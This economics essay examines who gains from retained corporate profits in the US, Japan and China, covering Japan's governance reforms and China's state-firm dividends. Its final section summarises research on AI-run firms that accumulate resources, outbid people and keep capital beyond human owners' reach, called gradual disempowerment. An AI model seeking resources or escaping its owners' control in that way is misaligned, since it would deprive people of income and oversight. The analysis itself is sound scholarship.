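Bauluz and colleagues divide each year's retained profits among the owners of companies, including households that own shares indirectly through pension and investment funds. In Britain in 2018, for example, claims on pension funds and insurers made up 30 per cent of household assets. These institutions held 36 per cent of their assets in shares, so about 11 per cent of household assets were shares held through them. A worker who has never bought a share may therefore own some of the profits that companies retain.

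But most of the profits belong to rich households. The table shows the share of household saving, including retained profits, that came from the richest tenth by wealth.

| | Around 1980 | Around 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 103% |
| Europe | 60% | 78% |
| China | less than 50% | 90% |

The American figure can exceed 100 per cent because other households together spent more than their income.

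Across the three economies, saving by the richest tenth rose by about 4 points of national income, and nearly all of the rise came from retained profits. Without them, this group's saving would have stagnated or fallen in the United States and Europe. Saving by the other nine-tenths fell from about 5 per cent of national income to around 1 per cent, as they put less into financial assets and borrowed more. The households that saved less were therefore mostly not the ones whose companies were saving more, so the fall in household saving is poor evidence that shareholders saved less because their companies saved more. If owners had fully offset a change in payout policy, their total saving would not have risen, but their share of profits was also growing, so the rise does not show how much they offset.

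These figures count each retained dollar as a full dollar gained by the owner. If weak shareholder rights make that dollar worth only 55 cents, Bauluz and colleagues overstate how much owners saved. The data also end in 2018, before the recent surge in American and Korean profits.

Governments own companies too, above all in China, where the state held around 60 per cent of corporate equity in 2018. Retained profits there add to public wealth, and whether people benefit depends on how the government uses it.

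In the United States, the savings of rich households have financed other people's borrowing. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) found that saving by the richest 1 per cent, including their share of business saving, was higher by about 3 per cent of national income after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s. Net investment did not rise with it, while the government ran larger deficits and the bottom 90 per cent of households saved less.

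Companies were one of the channels. Nonfinancial businesses built up deposits and money market funds from the mid-1990s, and banks and funds used that money to finance government and household debt. This is the case in the 100-unit example where companies lend out what they retain and other households borrow to keep up their spending. Between 1982 and 2007, the net household debt of the bottom 90 per cent (what they owed minus the household debt they held as an asset) grew by 39 percentage points of national income. According to Mian and colleagues, the richest 1 per cent financed about 30 per cent of that increase, partly through the companies they owned. To that extent, shareholders became richer because other households owed them more.

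## What happened in Japan when companies would not pay out their cash?

Japanese shareholders own the profits their companies retain, just as American shareholders do, but for decades after the Second World War they had little power to get those profits paid out. Managers decided whether to pay them out, with the support of banks and friendly companies. Japan is therefore an example of companies retaining profits when their legal owners have weak control.

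Shareholders who wanted money could sell their shares, but often at a poor price. In 2022 about half of the companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Prime market, its top tier, had a price-to-book ratio below one. This means the market value of their shares was less than the net assets (assets minus debts) in their accounts. About 40 per cent of Japan's 500 largest listed companies were below one, compared with about 5 per cent of the S&P 500.

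### Why companies kept so much

Large companies and banks used to hold each other's shares, partly to strengthen business ties and partly to block takeovers. By some estimates, these friendly shareholders owned nearly half of all listed shares around 1990. If they owned 40 per cent of a company and always voted with its managers, shareholders who wanted a higher dividend would need more than five-sixths of the remaining votes for a majority. Dividends paid to a friendly company also stayed inside the corporate sector until that company paid them out.

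Most directors were employees who had spent their careers at the company and owed their seats to its president. Reserves protected jobs in a recession, and few boards had anyone to argue for outside shareholders.

Companies also depended on a "main bank", which lent to them, owned some of their shares and often rescued them in a crisis. *Corporate Structure, Liquidity, and Investment* (Hoshi, Kashyap and Scharfstein, 1991) compared manufacturers that belonged to bank-centred groups with independent ones. Investment at the independent companies depended much more on how much cash they had, so a close relationship with a bank should have reduced the need for cash reserves. Yet *Bank Power and Cash Holdings* (Pinkowitz and Williamson, 2001) found that Japanese companies held more cash than American or German ones, especially when banks were powerful. Pinkowitz and Williamson concluded that strong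 banks had persuaded their customers to keep large balances, which benefited the banks.

As Japan's banks weakened, several large financial firms failed in 1997 and 1998, and companies that had relied on a main bank had reason to build up their own reserves.

By that time many companies were already repaying debt. Suppose a company has land worth 50, other assets worth 50 and debts of 70, so its net worth is 30. If the land loses half its value, net worth drops to 5. If the company then earns 5 a year and uses all of it to repay loans, after five years its debts are 45 and its net worth is 30 again. Its retained earnings have grown by 25 and it has been a net lender throughout, but it has no more cash than before. So many companies were repaying debt at once that spending fell across the economy, which the economist Richard Koo called a "balance sheet recession".

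Companies had mostly finished this repair by the mid-2000s. Cross-shareholdings had also shrunk, helped by a 2001 law that limited how many shares banks could own. Companies still kept lending, so debt and friendly shareholders can't be the whole explanation.

### Retained earnings are about twice the cash

Japan's nonfinancial companies had retained earnings of ¥654.8 trillion at the end of March 2026, a record for the fourteenth year in a row, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Firms’ April-June Ordinary Profits Hit Record High* (2026). A year earlier, they had ¥637.5 trillion in retained earnings and ¥301.0 trillion in cash and deposits, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Financial Statements Statistics of Corporations by Industry, Annually*.

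Retained earnings are much larger than companies' cash because companies have already spent much of the money on factories, shares and foreign subsidiaries. Some of the cash may be borrowed money rather than unspent earnings, since companies also owed ¥630.3 trillion in short-term and long-term loans.

Companies' cash has grown since then, reaching ¥282.4 trillion in June 2026, up 7.8 per cent from a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Financial Statements Statistics of Corporations by Industry, Quarterly (Apr.-Jun. 2026)* (2026). This quarterly survey leaves out the smallest companies, so its total is lower than the annual one. Companies had ¥76.95 trillion in time deposits in March 2026, the most in 26 years, according to *日기업 정기예금 26년래 최대..금리인상에 단기예금 쏠림* (서, 2026). Rising interest rates had made these deposits more attractive.

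Small companies hold their retained earnings very differently from large ones. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *日企獲利新高卻不加薪 政府減稅代償引爭議*, gives these changes between fiscal 2012 and fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026:

| Change, ¥ trillion | Retained earnings | Cash and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | +259.6 | +64.4 |
| Small and medium-sized companies | +90.7 | +82.2 |

More than half of the new cash was in small and medium-sized companies. Most of these have no outside shareholders because their managers own them, so weak shareholder control cannot explain why they keep the money in the business. Caution is a more likely reason, perhaps together with tax. Japan's governance reforms apply to listed companies, so they could not have released this cash.

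### Net lending and wages

Japan's nonfinancial companies became net lenders around 1998 and have remained so in almost every year since, often by several per cent of GDP. In the 2000s the government borrowed much of the money, but its deficit has since shrunk and foreigners now do most of the borrowing. In the last quarter of 2025, companies lent ¥0.5 trillion and households ¥5.9 trillion, while the government borrowed ¥1.9 trillion and the rest of the world ¥8.2 trillion, according to 星野 (2026), *資金循環統計（2025年10-12月期）*. Single quarters are a poor guide, since companies had lent ¥10.2 trillion in the previous quarter. The four-quarter average was roughly flat.

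Most of this surplus goes into direct investment abroad (星野 2025, *資金循環統計（2025年7-9月期）*). Part of what looks like hoarding is therefore overseas expansion, and its profits flow back to Japan.

Companies had enough money to invest at home. In fiscal 2024 they generated ¥98.0 trillion internally, from retained profits and depreciation, and spent ¥55.5 trillion on plant, equipment and software, according to the Ministry of Finance. They raised only ¥4.4 trillion from outside.

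Workers gained much less than companies did. By 吳's figures, companies' ordinary profits (operating profits plus financial income, minus interest) rose 2.6-fold between fiscal 2012 and fiscal 2025, while total staff costs rose 1.2-fold and average pay rose 13 per cent. Since fiscal 1993, profits have risen 6.1-fold and average pay about 10 per cent. In a poll by the broadcaster NHK, 78 per cent of people said they did not feel the economic recovery.

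Staff costs fell from 71.5 per cent of value added in fiscal 2020 to 64.2 per cent in fiscal 2024, according to the Ministry of Finance's annual survey. The pandemic exaggerates the fall, because profits collapsed in 2020 while companies went on paying their staff. The ministry leaves depreciation out of value added, so these shares are higher than those of Chen and colleagues. Pay has started to rise faster because of large increases in the annual spring wage negotiations and a higher minimum wage, but employees' income lagged behind prices for much of fiscal 2025, according to SCBRI's *2025年度経済概況*.

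### The reforms, from 2014 to 2026

Shinzo Abe's government made corporate governance part of its growth strategy in 2013. Its main tools were two "comply or explain" codes, under which a company or investor either follows each principle or says publicly why it does not. There is no fine for refusing.

The Stewardship Code of 2014 was for institutional investors, such as insurers and pension funds. Many had routinely voted with management, sometimes because they also sold the company insurance. Those that signed promised to monitor the companies they held shares in and publish a voting policy. A 2017 revision asked them to disclose their vote on each resolution, which made it harder to support management quietly. The government's giant pension fund signed in 2014 and expected its asset managers to take part.

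The Corporate Governance Code of 2015 called for listed companies to have at least two independent directors and to explain any shares they held for business reasons. In 2018 the authorities added that boards should check every year whether each such holding was worth its cost of capital. From 2021, Prime companies were supposed to fill at least a third of their boards with independent directors.

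In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies on its two main markets to compare their returns with their cost of capital, publish a plan for improvement and update it every year. Most people thought the request was aimed at companies trading below book value. The exchange said it did not want one-off buybacks or dividend increases in place of a plan. In January 2024 it began to publish a list of the companies that had responded, so that investors could see which had not.

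None of these measures dealt directly with cash. The 2026 revision of the Corporate Governance Code was the first to do so. *Japan's Corporate Governance Code* (Miyake & Partners, 2026) counts it as the third revision since 2015. Under a draft principle that the Financial Services Agency (2026) presented in February, boards would constantly review whether they were using cash and deposits effectively for investment and other purposes.

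The regulators received 147 responses to the draft, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Overview of the result of public consultation for the draft revisions* (2026). Some respondents wanted to let companies decide how much cash to hold, while others wanted companies to explain in detail how much they needed.

Under the final corporate governance code of July 2026, boards should keep reviewing how they allocate resources, and an official summary gives cash as an example of those resources. A company may still hold cash if it can show why it needs it, according to the Financial Services Agency's *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (2026). The agency also wants companies to favour investment that raises their long-term value over short-term shareholder returns. This is a change of emphasis, because the easiest way for managers to satisfy the earlier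 reforms was to pay out more.

### What changed afterwards?

Boards changed quickly. About a fifth of the companies on the exchange's top tier had two or more independent directors in 2014, and over nine-tenths did by 2018. Companies complied, but getting them to add directors is easier than getting them to change what they do with their money.

Before the codes existed, Aoyagi and Ganelli (2014), in *Unstash the Cash!*, followed Japanese companies over time and found that better-governed ones tended to hold less cash. This supported reform, but well-governed companies may differ in other ways, so the finding could not show how much cash a code would release.

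Better evidence of cause comes from the JPX-Nikkei 400, a share index launched in 2014 that selects companies largely for their profitability. Chattopadhyay, Shaffer and Wang (2020), in *Governance through Shame and Aspiration*, found that managers competing for a place in the index raised their companies' return on equity, partly for the sake of reputation. Most of the improvement came from higher profit margins, which companies achieved partly by cutting research spending relative to their size. Japanese managers therefore respond to public rankings, but a higher return on equity does not necessarily mean more investment.

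Nonfinancial companies paid ¥40.1 trillion in dividends in fiscal 2024, up from ¥26.2 trillion in fiscal 2020, according to the Ministry of Finance. 吳 calculates that large companies paid out 52.9 per cent of their net profits as dividends over fiscal 2012 to 2025. These figures overstate what reached outside investors because the ministry surveys individual companies, not groups. A subsidiary's dividend to its Japanese parent therefore counts as a payout by the subsidiary and as income for the parent.

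Buybacks have grown too. Listed companies bought back ¥18.7 trillion of shares in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to a count by the Japanese Communist Party in its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (*自社株買い 過去最多*, 2026). Ten companies made over 40 per cent of the purchases. 吳 puts buybacks at ¥22.1 trillion in fiscal 2025, so the two counts may use different definitions.

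The rise in payouts now seems to show up in retained earnings. The table combines the ministry's annual survey with fiscal 2025 figures from Jiji Press and 吳.

| Fiscal year, ¥ trillion | Net profit | Rise in retained earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74.4 | 38.3 |
| 2023 | 80.5 | 46.2 |
| 2024 | 89.6 | 36.5 |
| 2025 | 96.6 | 17.3 |

In fiscal 2025 companies made record profits, but their retained earnings grew by less than a fifth of those profits. Dividends explain much of the gap. Buybacks probably explain some of it, because a company that cancels the shares it has bought often deducts their cost from retained earnings. The surveyed companies also change from year to year, so confirming that growth in retained earnings has slowed will take another year or two of data.

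Share prices also rose, and in February 2024 the Nikkei 225 passed its December 1989 peak. The exchange's request may have helped, but the yen was weak and profits were at record levels, and both raise share prices without any change in governance. The exchange made its request to all the companies on its main markets at once, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with.

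Investment has responded least. Jiji Press reported that in April to June 2026 ordinary profits rose by 24.6 per cent from a year earlier, while capital spending rose by 1.6 per cent. Manufacturers earned 57 per cent more and invested 3.7 per cent less. Makers of information and communications equipment, which supply AI data centres, earned 2.7 times as much and cut their capital spending by 29 per cent, according to the Ministry of Finance's quarterly survey. One quarter proves little, but the 2026 code is supposed to narrow this gap between profits and investment.

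### Did shareholders gain at workers' expense?

Supporters think the reforms released capital that managers were wasting. The fund manager Asset Management One expected the 2026 revision to give the effort new momentum and lead to more investment and buybacks, according to Professional Pensions' *Japan pushes to end corporate cash hoarding in bid to increase investment*. Money that a company returns can go to businesses with better uses for it, and some of it reaches households. 星野 notes that interest and dividends helped raise household disposable income in 2025 while real wages were weak. Households' financial assets grew by 7.1 per cent to ¥2,386 trillion in the year to March 2026, partly because share prices rose, according to News On Japan's *Japanese Household Assets Hit Record 2,386 Trillion Yen*.

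Japanese individuals directly own only about a sixth of listed shares by value, and foreign investors own about a third. When companies pay out more cash, much of it goes abroad or to institutions. Pension funds slowly pass some of it on to Japanese households.

Critics say companies gave the money to the wrong people. *Akahata* complains that companies use their reserves to push up share prices instead of raising wages or investing. 吳 adds that shareholders spend less of their income than workers do, so a shift from pay to dividends weakens demand. The government then has to support households, for instance with a ¥5 trillion cut in the tax on food. 吳 also says only ¥14.6 trillion of the ¥96.6 trillion earned in fiscal 2025 went into investment that improves the Japanese economy. This figure probably covers only spending beyond the replacement of worn-out equipment. The equivalent in the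 ministry's figures for fiscal 2024 is about ¥12 trillion.

The national figures suggest the critics are right that pay fell behind, but higher dividends were not the main reason. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, staff costs rose by 17 per cent, capital spending by 33 per cent and dividends by 53 per cent. As a share of value added, staff costs fell by 7.3 points, while dividends rose by only 1.6 points, from 9.6 to 11.2 per cent. Giving staff that 1.6 points instead would have made up less than a quarter of the fall. Buybacks would add to the shareholders' side, although they count as a use of retained profit. Most of the share that workers lost stayed in companies' operating income.

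Regulators have moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. Jiji Press' *Expert Panel OKs Draft Revision of Corporate Governance Code* (2026) reports that the draft code was meant to discourage short-term payouts such as dividends and to steer money towards research and staff.

### Which statistics gave a warning, and how early?

The corporate saving rate rose in all ten of the world's largest economies, so it alone would not have singled out Japan. Japan's retained earnings are not a much better sign, because they have set a record every year since fiscal 2012, even in years when dividends grew fast.

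The earliest signal was companies' net lending, which turned positive around 1998. At first it had a harmless explanation, because companies were repaying the debts of the bubble years. An analyst could have called it a lasting problem only from the mid-2000s, when the debts were down and the lending continued. Low price-to-book ratios indicated that investors doubted they would ever get full value for the money, which net lending cannot show. Even together, the two measures cannot establish whether companies kept their cash because managers were weakly controlled or because an ageing country offered too few good projects. The large cash balances of owner-run companies suggest that a lack of good projects mattered too.

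Reform came slowly even after the problem was clear. The first code came sixteen years after companies became net lenders, and the exchange began pressing companies with low valuations nine years after that. The 2026 code was the first to require boards to review how their companies use cash, and companies have until July 2027 to report on how they are following it.

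## Who benefits from the profits that Chinese enterprises retain?

China's largest shareholder, the state, has ample power to collect company profits, whereas Japan's shareholders had little. Officials appoint the heads of major state firms, yet the state took no dividends from its companies from 1994 to 2007. Chinese citizens benefit from a state firm's retained profits only if the firm pays the government and the government spends the money on them, or if the firm's investments later raise their incomes.

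### How much Chinese enterprises save

China's flow-of-funds accounts show how income is divided among households, companies and government, and how much each saves. Liu Shijin (2025), a former deputy head of the State Council's Development Research Center, used the 2022 accounts in *收入分配不平衡和国企储蓄占比过高是制约消费两大因素*. Enterprises saved 27 trillion yuan, or 22.5 per cent of a GDP of about 120 trillion, compared with almost 14 per cent of GDP worldwide in 2015. Households also saved 27 trillion yuan, so each supplied about half of national saving. The 2023 accounts are now available, but these shares seldom change much in a year.

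Chinese enterprise saving rose fast after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *National saving and macroeconomic imbalances in China* (Liu, Song and Zhou) puts it at 23 per cent of GDP by 2007, about double its 1992 level, while household saving stayed near 20 per cent.

Chinese companies use their saving differently from Japanese ones. The table shows net lending in 2024, as reported in the People's Bank of China's *Flow of Funds Statement, 2024 (Financial Accounts)* (2025).

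| | Net lending, trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Households | +22.9 | +17.0% |
| Nonfinancial companies | −10.6 | −7.9% |
| Government | −11.3 | −8.4% |
| Financial companies | +1.9 | +1.4% |
| Rest of the world | −2.9 | −2.1% |

Nonfinancial companies invested everything they saved and borrowed another 10.6 trillion yuan. Some of the borrowers were vehicles local governments had set up to pay for infrastructure. This matches the case in the 100-unit example where companies invest what they retain, so, unlike in Japan, there was no corporate surplus to serve as a warning.

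### Why did enterprises save so much?

Many economists blame the state firms. In 1994, when the government overhauled the tax system, many of these firms were losing money and provided housing, clinics and schools for their workers, so the state let them keep whatever they earned after tax. They later shed workers and most of these duties. Profits surged in energy, finance and heavy industry, where many firms had monopolies, but the state still did not ask for dividends.

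Low costs also raised profits. Liu and colleagues list low-wage migrant labor, cheap land, controlled energy prices and cheap loans from state banks. Cheap loans take income directly from households. If a family earns 2 a year on a bank deposit of 100 when a free market would pay 4, the other 2 goes to the bank's borrowers as lower interest payments, which raises their saving.

Private firms had a different reason to save. *Growing Like China* (Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2011) models an economy in which private firms are more productive than state firms but cannot borrow much, so their owners have to pay for new machines out of past profits. Private firms gradually hire workers away from state firms, and wages stay low as long as there are state workers left to hire. Because the growing firms borrow little and the shrinking ones need fewer loans, banks have more deposits than they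 can lend at home and send the rest abroad. The model explains how China could invest heavily and still run a large trade surplus.

Who benefits depends on which explanation holds. A private owner who saves because the bank refuses her a loan ends up owning a bigger factory. When a state oil company retains its profit, no individual has a share to sell. In an essay published in English by The East is Read, the economist Xu Gao attributes China's high saving to a disconnect between companies and households. American shareholders can at least partly offset company saving by saving less themselves, but Chinese citizens have no practical way to offset a state firm's saving.

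### Why listed companies look ordinary

Bayoumi, Tong and Wei (2010), in *The Chinese Corporate Savings Puzzle*, compared 1,557 listed Chinese companies with more than 29,000 listed in 51 other countries from 2002 to 2007. Relative to their assets, the Chinese companies did not save significantly more than the world average. State-controlled and private companies in China also had similar saving rates and dividends. Liu and colleagues cite this work when they attribute high saving to the way state firms are governed, but its findings are evidence against that explanation.

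The finding is compatible with China's high corporate saving as a share of GDP, because Bayoumi and colleagues measured saving as a share of assets. If companies in two countries both save 6 per cent of their assets, but those assets are worth 200 per cent of GDP in one and 350 per cent in the other, corporate saving is 12 per cent of GDP in the first and 21 per cent in the second. China has invested so heavily that it probably resembles the second country.

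Dividends from a listed state company may also stay with its parent. Most big state groups list a subsidiary and keep the parent unlisted. Suppose the subsidiary earns 100 and pays out 40, of which 32 goes to a parent that owns 80 per cent of it. The subsidiary's payout looks normal by world standards. But if the parent pays the state nothing, as was the rule for almost all of the years studied, the group saves 92.

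Comparing private with state companies is a weak test of the Song model, because the private companies that manage to list are the ones with the best access to finance. But Bayoumi and colleagues show that badly governed listed firms were not the main reason for China's high saving.

### What state firms pay the state

The government brought dividends back in 2007, starting with firms owned by the central government. These firms pay part of their after-tax profit into a separate "state capital operations budget", at a rate that depends on the type of firm. *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* (Wang, 2026) lists the rates for 2025.

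| Share of after-tax profit owed | 2007 | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Oil, power, telecommunications, coal | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Metals, transport, electronics, trade, construction | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Defence firms, former research institutes | 0 | 10% | 20% |

Policy banks and very small firms are exempt.

In 2013 the Communist Party leadership promised that 30 per cent of the returns on state capital would go to the public finances by 2020, with more of the money spent on people's livelihoods. In 2020 even the tobacco monopoly had to hand over only 25 per cent of its profits. The finance ministry seems to have applied the target instead to the share of the state capital budget that it transferred to the general budget, and it raised that share by a few points a year. If the promise was about profits, the government met it five years late, and only for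 some firms.

In 2025, central firms paid 375 billion yuan, nearly 79 per cent more than in 2024. According to Wang, tobacco and resource firms provide over 70 per cent of the total.

Provinces and cities set their own rates for the share of profits that their state-owned firms must hand over. Jilin raised its base rate from 20 to 30 per cent in 2020, and Guangxi has charged 30 or 35 per cent since 2025, according to China Daily. Many firms pay nothing. The Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于上海市2026年市级国有资本经营预算（草案）的说明* covers 64 city-owned firms, of which 31 are expected to pay. The others are excused for reasons such as accumulated losses.

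### Where the money goes

The government used to return most of this money to state firms. It no longer does, according to combined central and local government figures in *关于2025年中央和地方预算执行情况与2026年中央和地方预算草案的报告* (2026), a report by China's Ministry of Finance.

| State capital budget, billion yuan | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 854.7 | 796.6 |
| Moved to general budgets | 574.1 | 530.5 |
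| Spent within the state capital budget | 264.7 | 292.1 |

The columns do not add up exactly because some money is carried over from one year to the next. About two-thirds of the 2025 revenue went to general budgets, which pay for schools, health care, defence and other public spending. Most of the 264.7 billion spent within the state capital budget went to state firms or to the costs of reforming them. The ministry planned to raise this spending in 2026, mainly to put more capital into central firms.

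A central oil company that earned 100 yuan after tax in 2025 owed the state 35 yuan under the new rates. The central government moved about 61 per cent of its state capital revenue to the general budget, so about 22 of the 35 yuan would have gone there.

Shanghai put more of its 2025 state capital budget into its firms than into social insurance. According to the city's final accounts, 4.45 billion yuan went to technology projects at city-owned firms and 2.64 billion went to the city's social insurance fund.

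State capital budget revenue rose by 39.8 per cent year on year in the first seven months of 2026, to 257.5 billion yuan, and the central part rose by 84.8 per cent, according to Caixin's *China's State Capital Budget Revenue Jumps 40% as SOE Remittances Rise* (2026). The government raised the central remittance rates only late in 2025, so part of the increase reflects the higher rates. The budget also includes money from selling state assets, so not all of its revenue is dividends.

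### Did households benefit?

The 574 billion yuan that reached general budgets in 2025 was about 410 yuan per person in China, or 1 per cent of average disposable income. It paid for 2 per cent of general government spending, but probably not for many new services. General budget revenue fell by 1.7 per cent that year, and the economist Luo Zhiheng told Wang that the most immediate reason for the higher rates was to close the gap between revenue and spending. Households may still have gained, since the government might otherwise have cut services.

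Pensions offer a more direct route to households. In 2017 the government ordered state firms to transfer 10 per cent of their state-owned shares to social security funds. By the end of 2020 the central government had transferred shares worth 1.68 trillion yuan in 93 firms and financial institutions. If these shares paid a dividend of 3 per cent, they would bring in about 50 billion yuan a year, less than half a per cent of the 11.1 trillion yuan that social insurance funds spent in 2025. The funds also took in 1.46 trillion yuan more than they spent that year, so money that enters them may not reach a pensioner for years.

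Liu Shijin wants the government to transfer more state shares, especially to the basic pension scheme for residents without a formal job. The assets would stay the same, but people could spend the income from them. He estimates that the state owns two-thirds of company equity. If saving is divided in proportion to ownership, about 18 trillion yuan of the 27 trillion that enterprises saved in 2022 belonged to the state. Part of this only replaced worn-out equipment, but payments to the state, even at their 2025 level, were less than a twentieth of the 18 trillion.

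Whether all this has left households with an unusually small share of output depends on how that share is measured. The table uses data from Xinhua's *China Yearbook 2025* (2026), which takes its household income figures from surveys.

| | 1978 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household disposable income per head, share of GDP per head | 44% | 46% | 43% |
| Consumption by households and government, share of GDP | 62.0% | 63.9% | 56.6% |
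| Investment, share of GDP | 38.3% | 33.7% | 40.6% |

Liu Shijin estimates that household income was 66 per cent of GDP in 2022, which he considers normal for a rich country. His figure comes from the national accounts, which capture income that surveys miss, and it includes services such as schooling that the government provides to households. By his numbers, consumption is low mostly because households save a third of their income, and a small group of rich households does most of the saving.

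McMahon and Polk (2025) argue in *China's Economic Transition* that households do receive too little. Household consumption was 39 per cent of GDP in 2023, compared with an average of 59 per cent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. McMahon and Polk blame weak welfare programmes, which push people to save, and policies that divert wealth from households to companies. These views overlap more than they seem to. If the government spent state profits on pensions and health care, households would have more income and less reason to save it.

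China spends a lower share of GDP on welfare than OECD countries do, but the gap is smaller than some comparisons suggest. Liu and colleagues put Chinese social spending at 5 per cent of GDP in 2023, against 21 per cent in the OECD. But China's social insurance funds alone paid out 9.9 trillion yuan that year, or 7.7 per cent of GDP, so the 5 per cent figure must leave out much of what the OECD figure includes.

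Lu (2026), in *Scale and Utilization of China's Public Sector Resources*, counts taxes, retained state-firm profits, depreciation of public assets and other income as public resources, which came to 48 per cent of GDP in 2023. The government and its firms used 25.5 points of this for investment and other support for production, and 22.5 points for public and household consumption. Lu thinks this pattern helped China catch up with richer countries but now makes weak demand worse, because private firms can already expand supply when people want to buy more.

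The strongest evidence that people benefited is the growth in their incomes. According to Xinhua, real disposable income per head was 34 times as high in 2024 as in 1978, the same increase as GDP per head. Since 2000 it has grown 6.8-fold, against 5.9-fold for GDP per head. Households therefore shared fully in the growth that this investment helped to produce, mostly through wages and their own businesses. But income growth does not show that state firms used their profits well. Liu and colleagues describe private firms as generally more productive, so the same money might have raised incomes more in private hands, and higher dividends would have let people consume more along the way.

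Higher payouts reduce investment. Trivium China's *Beijing’s SOE cash grab is undermining 2026 investment growth* (2026) estimates that they could cut fixed investment growth by 2.3 percentage points this year. That is over a trillion yuan, about seven times the extra money that central firms paid in 2025. The estimate makes sense only if the firms would have borrowed several yuan for each one they kept, so the true effect is probably smaller.

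## How could a firm run by AI build up capital that benefits no person?

Chinese state firms kept most of their profits for years, but the government could make them pay those profits out once it decided to. A firm's capital benefits no person only if nobody can draw dividends from it, sell it or tax it. Some researchers think this could happen if the economy no longer needed people.

### An economy that does not need people

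In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets serve people largely because companies need them as workers and customers. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A company that offers people nothing they want loses its staff and customers, whatever its managers care about.

AI could remove both kinds of dependence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers will outcompete those that insist on human checks, and that investors will favour the fastest-growing companies. Companies could then sell mainly to one another. A data centre might buy chips from a chipmaker, which then spends the money on computing from the data centre, with no human customer involved.

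Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and most of the economy ends up serving AI operations. In "absolute disempowerment", AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, even though total output is growing.

An AI-run firm might keep expanding because resources help with almost any goal. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give the example of an AI warehouse manager that can do its job better with more stock and computing power. Firms whose AI managers waste money go bankrupt, so the surviving firms tend to guard and build up their resources. Human managers who like independence from shareholders behave similarly.

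None of this explains why the firm's owners would stop getting their money. Kulveit and colleagues say little about that, beyond suggesting that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

### A model in which AI's share tends to one

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka put the idea into an equation in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Without taxes and transfers, it says:

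people's income = (1 − a) × income from capital + wages + (1 − b) × income from AI services

Here a and b are the shares of capital and AI services whose income does not go to a country's residents. Growiec and colleagues first define them as the shares that foreigners own, then point out that residents lose the same amount if the income goes to AI systems instead. The two cases differ for the world as a whole, because income that goes to foreigners still goes to people.

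Once AI can do every essential task, wages shrink towards zero as a share of income. So does income from AI software, because companies can copy it onto any available machine. Computers and robots remain scarce, so nearly all income goes to physical capital, and how much of it people receive depends on how much companies pay out.

Growiec and colleagues expect *a* to approach one if AI systems reinvest their income in more computers and robots while the human part of the economy grows slowly. The table illustrates this with invented growth rates of 3 per cent a year for people's capital and 10 per cent for AI's.

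| Year | People's capital | AI's capital | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 35 | 279 | 28 | 9% |
| 70 | 784 | 790 | 50% |
| 105 | 2,206 | 22,194 | 91% |

People's capital grows 22-fold, but their share of the total falls from 99 to 9 per cent. Inequality among people may decline at the same time, so ordinary inequality statistics could improve while people's share of capital shrinks.

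The result depends on Growiec and colleagues' assumptions that AI systems already own some capital and that this capital grows faster than people's. If people owned the fast-growing firms, *a* would stay at zero.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study the extreme case, in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people can consume only what the government taxes from it. Suppose the entity has 120 left after a year's production and its own spending. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to reinvest. Without the tax, the capital grows faster and people never consume any of it.

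In the simplest version, the best tax rate depends only on how patient people are. If they value consumption next year at 96 per cent of consumption this year, the rate is 4 per cent. It rises to about 11 per cent if capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax and people are less willing to wait for the benefits.

### Owners who cannot force a payout

A firm's human owners may have no practical way to get its profits. In an American corporation the directors decide on dividends, and courts rarely overrule them. In a 1919 exception, Michigan's supreme court made the Ford Motor Company pay a special dividend of about $19 million after Henry Ford had said he would rather spend the profits on expansion and cheaper cars.

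American tax law also discourages hoarding. If a company keeps profits to spare its shareholders income tax, it owes a 20 per cent tax on whatever exceeds the reasonable needs of its business. But expansion counts as a reasonable need, so a firm that reinvested everything in data centres would probably not owe the tax.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human. An AI cannot sit on the board, but directors could routinely approve whatever it recommended. Shareholders could still replace the directors or sell their shares. If a founder holds most of the votes, other shareholders may be powerless, but the founder is a person who can take money out.

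Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company for AI agents, the "A-corp". Its owners would be people whose identities the public could look up. AI systems would run it using a digital key, which banks and suppliers could check before accepting a payment or contract. The AI manager could give other AIs limited keys, for example to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything done with the full key as the company's own act, so an AI that held it could spend the company's money freely.

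The owners could still take all the assets as dividends and close the company. If the company was doing well, they might instead let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. That money would benefit no person directly, but the owners would decide how much the AI received. The proposal also relies on governments to tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds.

### Firms that own one another

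Firms can also delay payouts to households by owning one another. For example, three companies could form a ring in which each is 90 per cent owned by another company in the ring and 10 per cent by households. If each earns 10 from its business and pays out half of its total income, including the dividends it receives, each pays about 9.1 in dividends. Of that, 8.2 goes to another company in the ring and 0.9 to households. Without the ring, households would receive 5 from each company.

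Households also own only a tenth of the shares in each company, so the companies could outvote them. Delaware law prevents this in a ring where each company controls the next, because a company cannot vote its own shares through subsidiaries it controls, so the households' 10 per cent would decide. Looser networks, like the cross-shareholdings that protected Japanese managers, can escape such rules because no company controls another.

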